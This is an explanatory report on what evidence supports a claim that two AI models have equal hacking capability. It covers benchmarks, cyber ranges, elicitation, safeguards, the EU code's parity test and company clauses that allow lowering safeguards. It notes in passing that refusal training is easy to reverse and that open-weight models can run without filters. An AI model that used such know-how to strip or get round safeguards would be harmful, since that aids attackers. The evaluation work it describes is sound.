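# The Evidence Needed to Claim That Two AI Models Have Equal Dangerous Capabilities

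## Dangerous capabilities and how they are tested

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, compared how well two models attacked three simulated computer networks. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about as good as Claude Mythos 5, an American model released only to selected organisations. This is a parity claim, a statement that two models are equal, or close enough to equal, in a dangerous capability.

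A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it, such as building working cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. The public evidence is much richer for cyberattacks, partly because a hacking test can run on a sealed-off computer.

Parity claims can affect whether a model is released or restricted. A company can argue that releasing a model adds little danger because an equally capable one is already on the market. Parity can also be a reason to restrict a model. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders because of its hacking skill, so a claim that a later model matches it raises the question of whether that model should be on general release. A parity claim can also help to lift a restriction. After the US government put export controls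 on two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued, as part of the company's public defence, that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

### From a flaw to an attack

A child wants the biscuits in the pantry, but her parents have locked it. She notices that the latch on a kitchen cupboard does not quite catch. That alone gets her no biscuits. After some fiddling, she finds that a ruler pushed in at the right height lifts the latch every time. The pantry key hangs inside the cupboard, and a stool in the pantry lets her reach the biscuit tin.

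In cybersecurity, a vulnerability is a flaw in a piece of software. An exploit is a program or input that uses such a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. The most severe result of an exploit is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. In exploit chaining, an attacker combines several flaws or steps into one attack that none of them would allow alone. On a company's network, for example, the first computer an attacker controls may hold a password for the next one, and so on up to the machine the attacker was after.

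A model can be strong at one step of hacking and ordinary at another. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, credits Claude Mythos Preview with a large advance in writing exploits and a much less certain one in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. Two models described as equal "at hacking" may therefore be equally good at finding flaws but differ in their ability to exploit them.

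### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather is a model's answers to a set of questions with known answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes several such sets. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's US counterpart; Z.ai is a Chinese AI company.) One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most other people get wrong. A high score is good evidence that a model has knowledge, but poor evidence that it can use that knowledge to carry out a long piece of work. Testers also use questions to see what a model will refuse. CAISI gave each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests and a set of sensitive questions about biology. The biology score reflects whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so two models with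 the same score could differ widely in what they know.

A capture-the-flag task is a contained hacking puzzle that a model solves by finding a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is automatic and a tester can run dozens of puzzles, so the tasks are useful for comparing models skill by skill. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the tasks have four levels, from those suited to a technical person with little security experience to those that require ten or more years in the field. CAISI built its own collection from 285 hard puzzles on a training platform that Arizona State University developed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even the expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines.

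Exploit-building tests start from a real flaw that the software's developers have since fixed. Older ones stop early. On CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, the model reads a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. That demonstrates that the flaw exists and that an attacker could reach it. It does not demonstrate that anyone could do harm with it, a distinction that Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, draw with some care. (In the kitchen, the child has rattled the latch.) They describe two newer tests that go further:

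- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It gives credit for 16 separate abilities on the way from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, and a program checks each of them.
- ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system and in other common software. The model succeeds only if it runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag, and if a second AI model judges that it used the intended flaw.

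The standard version of ExploitGym turns off common security defences, while ExploitBench leaves them on, so the two can rank the same pair of models differently. These tests are the best available measure of how far a model can get in turning a flaw into actual damage. Because the testers give the model the flaw at the start, a score does not show whether the model would have found it unaided.

To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete an attack of many steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ranges resemble real intrusions more closely than other automated tests do, but they are easy because the model starts with access to the network,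 a route to the goal definitely exists, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes from a completed run only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. Failures are even harder to interpret. When a model stalls after step 11, testers cannot tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the hacking skill for step 12 or lost track of a long plan.

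None of these tests involve human participants. In a trial with people, one group of volunteers gets a model and another gets only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference in their results is the model's uplift, meaning how much better people do the task with the model than without it. Comparing two models requires a separate group for each. Trials directly measure whether a model makes a person more dangerous, which has to be inferred from other tests. But they are slow and expensive, and the volunteers have to work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

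Records of real use are the final source of evidence. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded each month and found a steep rise when Mythos Preview reached defenders. Unlike benchmark results, these records come from outside the laboratory. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the rise may come from increased effort, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. The absence of harm is also hard to interpret. Some sceptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that the ability is overrated, that the safeguards worked, or that attackers are slow to change their habits.

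### Weights, safeguards and elicitation

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. AISI acknowledges that open weights let users keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and that some safety research is impossible without them. However, the developer can no longer see what people do with the copies or take them back.

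Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and they add other safeguards around it. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and block whatever looks harmful, and deliberately sets them to catch many requests that are probably innocent. It also keeps records of use to spot patterns of misuse. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can do so without the classifiers and monitoring, and AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse. Unlike these measures, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data lowers the model's ability to help as well as its willingness. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, cut hacking data in this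 way before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

What a model can do therefore depends on whether one tests the bare model or the product on sale. CAISI measures the two separately. Its ability tests used versions of the American models without the surrounding safeguards but with their trained-in refusals intact. Its safeguard tests used the public versions. Most parity claims about hacking concern the bare model, but readers can easily mistake them for claims about the product.

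A low score may also mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more tools, a larger computing budget or further training. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Even a short prompt can affect results. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that only specified the format of the reply (an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence). Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. AISI acknowledges that its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special elicitation effort for them. Some of the measured gap between two models can therefore result from differences in the testers' effort.

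### Who runs the tests

AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Department of Commerce, according to its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model. The two sometimes work together, and CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Unlike ordinary customers, both can test closed models with the surrounding safeguards off. Neither has a model to sell, but both belong to governments with a stake in the AI race, and CAISI's parent department also administers American export controls.

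Companies have a more obvious interest in how these comparisons turn out. Z.ai published figures that put its GLM-5.3 close behind two American models at writing exploits, but the ranking covers only the models that Z.ai chose to test, as Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic has made comparisons with opposite implications. In June 2026, when its own model was under restriction, it stressed how capable weaker models were. In September, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a competitor's model was similar to Mythos Preview and that the competitor's safeguards were lax. Both comparisons may well be correct, but each suited Anthropic's interests at the time.

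Security vendors also publish comparisons. For example, Irregular, which builds hacking tests that AI companies use, published *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Vendors that sell testing or protection benefit from alarming results, while a vendor whose product runs on cheap models benefits from a finding that expensive models are little better.

A result can be correct even when the tester has an interest in it, and outsiders can check some of this work. For example, Anthropic ran its own Claude models on ExploitBench, then gave the full transcripts to the academics who built the test, and they verified the scores.

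### The models

Eight names come up again and again in the public comparisons.

| Model | Maker | Date (2026) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | 7 April | Closed; selected defenders only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | April | Closed; on public release with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | 9 June | Closed; on public release with strong safeguards |
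| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic (US) | 9 June | Closed; selected partners, with fewer safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 16 June | Open weights |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July | Open weights, which followed the launch |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | August | Selected security partners at first; open weights by mid-September |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 23 October | Open weights since November |

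Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A hacking score for "Fable 5" can therefore describe the full model, a blocked model or Opus 4.8, depending on how the testers set it up. The Kimi models are also related. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a good deal of further training. Mythos Preview has an early version and a stronger one that defenders received in April. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview to people looking at the early version's scores.

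AISI treats Mythos 5 as a marker of where the best closed models stood in June 2026, so a model that matches it in December has caught up with the June frontier. Stronger models have appeared since June. Moonshot AI's launch post already compares K3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

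## Stating the claim and the decision that rests on it

In the spring of 2026, several commentators concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. The evidence was public and came from a government tester, but by June it pointed the other way. The problem was mostly that each side could define "matches" differently.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

AISI ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ten times each on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three runs and GPT-5.5 in two. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported this result and that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, but judging by these results, OpenAI needed less than one month.

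The AI Security Institute (AISI) then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the model saved during development). Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in three of ten. By then, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones three times.

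The model had changed but kept the same name. People who called the two models equal were often right about the early version, which Epoch AI puts very close to GPT-5.5, but the defenders had the stronger April version. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the April version's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

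The choice of test also mattered, because several of the benchmarks people first used were close to saturated. AISI has six short-format tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. It allowed the models 2.5 million tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write) per task. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well after AISI lifted the limit. Anyone who looked only at those tasks would have called the models equal, but GPT-5.5 had not completed a single run of Cooling Tower.

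To make a claim like this testable, its author has to settle six things.

| Part of the claim | What "GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview" leaves open | One testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The early Mythos Preview or the April one | GPT-5.5 as released in April 2026; Mythos Preview as defenders received it on 7 April |
| Safeguards | The bare model or the product | Both models without refusals or filters |
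| Ability | Puzzles, exploits or whole attacks | Completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones |
| Budget | Tokens, tools and number of attempts | 100 million tokens per run, with the same harness |
| Margin | How large a gap still counts as equal | Completion rates within 10 percentage points |
| Date | When the comparison held | Tests run in May 2026 |

Together, the entries in the right-hand column make the claim one that a test could prove wrong. Six completed runs out of ten against three is a gap of 30 percentage points, well outside the margin. The original result, two against three, is a gap of 10 points, right at the edge of the margin, and ten runs per model are too few to distinguish a real difference of that size from luck.

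The token budget is easy to overlook. The AI Security Institute found that recent models gain disproportionately from a higher token limit, and it expects range results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Two models can therefore perform equally on a small budget and very differently on a large one. The budget in the claim should be one that a real attacker could afford, regardless of what the tester spent.

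Testers should justify the margin they choose. Suppose that an attacker can retry freely and that each attempt is independent. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs three attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds 70% of the time needs two, so the difference of 10 points saves the attacker one attempt. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time reaches the same 90% chance in 22 attempts, while no number of attempts is enough for a model that succeeds 0% of the time. Here the same difference of 10 points determines whether the attack is possible at all. A margin of 10 points may therefore be sensible for high success rates but too wide for low ones. Testers should also set the margin before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose one that the results satisfy.

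### "No more than", "at least" and "equal"

People who say that two AI models are on a par may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. A company that wants lighter rules for a new model argues that the model is *no more capable than* an existing one. An agency that wants to warn about a new model argues that the model is *at least as capable as* one the agency already worries about. The third claim, that the models are *equal*, combines the other two.

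A demonstration can be enough to justify a warning. Mythos Preview caused concern partly because it could take over a small simulated network from start to finish. If another model takes over the same network under the same conditions, clumsy testing cannot have created that success, and better testing could only raise the estimate of what the model can do. The demonstration shows only that the new model can match what Mythos Preview has been seen to do, and Mythos Preview may be capable of more. That hardly matters for a warning, because the concern came from what people had seen. One success does not show how reliably the new model can repeat it.

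"No more capable than" is a claim about what a model cannot do, and no demonstration can establish that. Testers have to search for a greater ability and fail to find it, and their failure is evidence only if the search would probably have found the ability had it been there. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. The newer checkpoint then completed the whole range, so the first failure was not a ceiling on what "Mythos Preview" could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

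In the example of the child and the biscuits, a parent who finds the tin empty knows that the child can get into the pantry. Finding it full on Sunday evening suggests that the child can't, but only if she was at home all weekend, hungry and often alone in the kitchen.

A search capable of finding greater ability would use a version of the model that does not refuse, good tools and a budget so large that increasing it no longer improves the results. It would also include tasks that the reference model fails, since otherwise a stronger model could not score higher. Testers can check the search by running it on a model whose ability they already know. If the search misses that ability, its failure to find the ability in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

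A company that wants lighter rules therefore has an incentive to test less thoroughly. The less effort its testers make, the weaker the new model looks, and the easier it becomes to report that the model is no more capable than the last one. Testers who want to support a warning have the opposite incentive, because they need to put in enough effort to find a dangerous capability.

### How sure one has to be

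Suppose that *p* is the probability, given all the evidence, that two models are equal within the margin. There are two ways to be wrong. Treating the models as equal when there is a real gap has some cost *A*. Treating them as different when they are equal has some cost *B*. The expected cost of acting on parity is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected cost of refusing to act on it is *p* × *B*. Acting on parity is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

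*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose a company wants to release a model with light safeguards because it believes an equally capable model is already in wide use. If it wrongly assumes parity, attackers get a better tool than they had, and if it wrongly assumes a gap, its customers put up with unnecessary refusals for a few months. Using invented numbers, say the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second. The threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), so parity must be more than 90% likely before the company acts on it. At 80%, the claim is probably true, but the company should still keep stronger safeguards, because acting on the claim has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for keeping them.

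The same formula applies to an agency deciding whether to restrict a new model as it already restricts an older one. For the agency, the worse mistake is to assume a gap that does not exist. If that mistake is nine times as bad as the other, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 9), and the agency should act once parity is more than 10% likely. If the evidence makes parity 40% likely, the agency is right to restrict and the company would be wrong to relax, even though they agree about how likely parity is.

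This is a reason to be careful when reusing a parity claim to support a different decision. An agency may reasonably warn, on fairly thin evidence, that a model "could be comparable" to a restricted one. If a company then quotes the warning to argue for fewer restrictions, as it might in a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5, the claim needs much stronger evidence than the agency needed for its warning.

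More testing is usually also an option. In the illustration above, with parity 80% likely, the better choice had an expected loss of 0.8 units. Perfect information would remove that loss, so testing that provided it would be worth up to 0.8 units, including any loss from the delay. Real tests give imperfect information and are worth less. Nobody knows the true losses precisely, but writing down even a rough ratio forces the person making the claim to say which mistake they consider worse.

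### Why equal capability is not equal risk

In May 2026, according to Axios, around 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was publicly available with strict guardrails, and OpenAI gave versions with fewer guardrails only to defenders it had vetted. Even if the two models had been equally capable, a criminal would have faced different obstacles with each. He would have had to get into one of those organisations or steal the model to use Mythos Preview, whereas he could have opened an account to use GPT-5.5 but would then have had to get past its guardrails.

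The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies that build AI models, lists sources of risk other than a model's capabilities. These include how a company releases the model, how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

Price can matter more than a modest difference in skill. If failed attempts don't harm the attacker, the average cost of a success is the price of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose one model succeeds in 30% of runs and each run costs $1,000. A success then costs about $3,300 on average. If a weaker model succeeds in only 10% of runs but each run costs $50, a success costs $500 on average. A report that compared only success rates would wrongly rank the weaker model as less worrying.

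The likelihood of parity required also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters within hours, but neither remedy works once the weights are public. A false parity claim about a closed model does damage until somebody notices, whereas for an open-weight model the damage may continue for as long as the model is useful to attackers. This longer-lasting damage raises *A* in the formula above. If it makes the first mistake 49 times as harmful as the second, parity has to be more than 98% likely.

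These differences all affect marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already allow. The argument that a new model adds little risk because an equal already exists depends on the choice of reference model. Parity with a model that anyone can download, at a similar price and with no effective safeguards, is good evidence about what criminals can already do, while parity with a model that only 40 trusted organisations hold is almost no evidence. The right reference for marginal risk is therefore the most dangerous model that attackers can actually use, which may be much less capable than the most capable model in existence.

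### How the reference model drifts

Suppose a regulator allows a company to skip some checks if its new model scores no more than 5 points above its last one. The first model completes 30% of attacks on a test range, and its successors complete 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. The company can skip those checks for every successor, even though the last model scores 25 points above the first.

Progress is fast enough for this to matter. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. That is about 16% a month, which a reviewer could mistake for noise, but nearly a factor of six over a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The jump between the two versions of Mythos Preview happened under one name, so a rule that applied only to new model names would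 have missed it.

Medicine has had the same problem for decades. When an effective treatment exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by less than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the first drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 5 points. If each new drug is compared with the one before it, the next may cure about 65%, then 60%, 55%, and 50%. After four successful trials, the newest drug could be no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this gradual loss of effectiveness biocreep.

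Drug researchers guard against drift mainly by keeping the point of comparison fixed. They compare each new drug with the treatment that has the best evidence behind it, which may not be the latest one. They derive the margin from the old placebo trials, for example by requiring the new drug to keep at least half of the benefit that those trials established. The equivalent for AI is to compare every new model with one fixed reference model, or with what people could do without such models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses baselines of the second kind. To decide whether a model reaches its "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same when a rival releases a new model.

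Drug regulators also worry about sloppy trials. If many patients forget to take their pills, two drugs will look alike even if one works better. In an ordinary trial, this hurts a company trying to prove that its drug works, but in a non-inferiority trial it helps. Regulators therefore check whether the old drug performed as well as it did in earlier trials. Testers of AI models can do the same. If a model completes a range in three of ten runs at AISI but never in another laboratory, something is probably wrong with that laboratory's set-up, and its finding of "no difference" between two models deserves little trust.

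### The European test

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models already contain a formal parity test. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers can meet these duties by following the code of practice or in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was to begin a year later.

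Under the code, a company gets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The reference model must first meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its report delivered to the EU's AI Office. The company must also have enough insight into the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code presumes this when the model is the company's own, or when the company has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

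The new model then has to pass three tests against it:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, of both general ability and the specific dangerous capability, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
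- There are no known differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to expect a rise.

The company must allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". For example, if a benchmark score is uncertain by 4 points, a new model that ties with the reference has not clearly passed. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so in practice the company proposes one and the AI Office can question it.

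If a model passes, the company avoids some expensive duties. It need not have independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip its six-monthly update to the AI Office. It must still send the AI Office a report before release, and that report must justify the comparison.

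The code handles several points better than most public argument about parity does. In its comparisons, "model" means a single version, which would have prevented the confusion over Mythos Preview. It also requires a company to have insight into the reference model, which makes it hard to claim parity with a rival's closed model. OpenAI could hardly have used the spring's range results to escape any of these duties, because it did not have Anthropic's weights. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

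The benchmark test is the weak point. "Scores no higher than" is a claim about what a model cannot do, and the code lets a company support it with light-weight benchmarks, the kind of evidence least likely to reveal an unexpected ability. Nearly any two strong models will score about the same on a saturated benchmark. The third test makes up for some of this, but it covers only known differences, and a company that has not looked hard will know of few. Passing also removes the independent evaluation that might have found the others.

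It is debatable whether the code prevents drift. A reference model that was not on the market before July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. On a strict reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment through a comparison has not completed it and cannot be the reference for the next model, which would break the chain. But the text does not explicitly rule out using such a model as a reference, and its allowance for small increases lets a chain drift. The AI Office could settle the matter by requiring every comparison to use a fully assessed model as its reference.

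The code contains a second, simpler comparison. Companies normally have to protect their models' weights against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing such a model. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed ones. The exemption also assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale. A closed model might be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking but better at biology, and the code does not make clear whether such a model counts as inferior.

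### Company frameworks

The large AI companies have written their own rules for dangerous capabilities, and some of these take rivals' models into account. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model that has reached OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level there without comparable safeguards. A model is High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a model has been released without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change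 publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, with evidence that they are.

Even without this clause, rivals' releases affect OpenAI's decisions. Its internal safety group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds as one factor in judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

The clause requires two kinds of parity claim, although it does not use the term. To show that a rival has reached the High level, OpenAI needs only a demonstration. To show that weaker safeguards would not add to the overall risk, it needs to show something close to "our model is no more dangerous than the rival's". Two models can both be High and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so the second claim needs its own evidence even when the first is beyond doubt.

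OpenAI has been revising the *Preparedness Framework*. In May it published a separate framework for European and Californian law and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite in August because the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. Anyone who relies on such a clause should give the date of the version they mean.

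The other three big American developers took different approaches in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic undertook to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* made the company's adoption of its own measures depend in part on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* built the comparison into the threshold, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model with an available equal might never reach it. The reference model therefore matters more under Meta's framework than under OpenAI's clause, because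 the comparison comes before any safeguard is required and the company never has to admit publicly that it is lowering its standards.

There is a serious case for such clauses. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, strict filters on another model will stop few attackers, because attackers will use the downloadable one. The filters will still block security staff testing their own systems. A careful company may also lose customers to a careless one, whose model then becomes the one most people use. Comparisons like the European one have a practical argument in their favor too, because outside evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on a model that can do something new than on a slightly cheaper copy of last year's.

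The clauses have nevertheless worried people outside the companies, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. One concern is a race to the bottom. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival for that reason, but it could be only slightly more protective. If several companies follow the same rule, the least careful developer in the world sets the level of protection for all of them.

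Marginal reasoning can also go wrong when everyone uses it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models on the market with weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that strengthening its safeguards alone wouldn't hinder attackers, because they could use the other two models. Together the companies are responsible for the entire risk, yet the argument gives none of them a reason to act. The argument works much better when the reference model is one that nobody can withdraw, such as an open-weight model already on thousands of computers, because the risk would then remain whatever the companies agreed.

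Circumstances can also change back. A rival may repair its safeguards a month after a company has cited their weakness. The European code has a six-month limit for a reference model that loses its status, but OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring safeguards once the reason for lowering them is gone.

Finally, the company making the comparison usually benefits from it. It can test its own model without restrictions but can test a closed rival only through the public product, where filters can hide the model's capabilities. It can find out fairly easily whether the rival's safeguards are weak. To find out whether its own model is more capable than the rival's, it would need access that competitors have little reason to grant. A government tester such as AISI or CAISI is better placed to answer that question.

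## Choosing tasks that reach the dangerous ability

Even with full access to two models, testers can compare them only on the tasks they set. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents attack the same Android apps in two ways. All five agents broke the security of the same 2 of 12 apps when they attacked from outside with an ordinary user's account. When they attacked through a malicious app on the victim's phone, the weakest agent succeeded against 2 of 13 apps and the strongest against 7. Testers who tried only the outside attacks would have reported that the five agents were equal.

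Hacking tasks run roughly from easy to hard:

1. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that the tester has picked out.
2. Finding a flaw in a whole codebase, which may run to millions of lines.
3. Building a working exploit for a known flaw.
4. Chaining several flaws or steps into a complete attack.
5. Attacking unfamiliar software with only a goal to go on.

The order of difficulty can vary, since finding a subtle flaw can be harder than exploiting an obvious one. But two models performing equally well on an easy task is weak evidence that they would do so on a harder one, and much of the public argument about Claude Mythos Preview came from people who compared models on the easiest task.

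### Recognising a flaw that someone else has found

In April 2026, Anthropic showcased Mythos Preview with a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network, and Anthropic reported that the model had found it and built the exploit on its own. Within days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight much cheaper models had all recognised the same flaw. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. The smallest of the eight models uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

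The models had a lot of help. Fort cut the flawed function out of the surrounding code, explained that it handled credentials arriving over the network, and pointed out that one of its values came from the sender. Each model then gave a single answer, without tools. The models only had to notice the flaw in a function they were shown, without searching the rest of the code for it.

Fort also tested the models on a subtler flaw, which had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. This time he gave them a hint about the kind of arithmetic error to consider. Only one of the eight worked out the whole flaw, and another came close. One of the others had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

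After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran seven models on both versions. All seven found the flaw in the original every time, but only one called the repaired version safe in every run, and three reported a flaw in it in all three runs. A model that calls all code vulnerable would score 100% on a test that contains only vulnerable code, so part of the eight-out-of-eight result may reflect a tendency to report flaws whether or not they exist.

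Fort acknowledged that he did not test whether the models could find the flaw in a full codebase or build an exploit. He called his results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a full codebase. The models described how an attack might work, but none of them proposed the step in Mythos Preview's exploit that he considered truly creative, and he did not test their alternatives. He wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree" and that he objected only to the suggestion that such abilities were exclusive to it. His results support a parity claim about recognising one fairly simple flaw in a prepared piece of code. They do not show that small models match Mythos Preview at hacking, because Fort did not test that.

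### Searching without the hint

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, tested how much this kind of help matters. It ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each on the same two flaws. The models received the whole file that contained the flaw in one version of the test and only the flawed function in the other.

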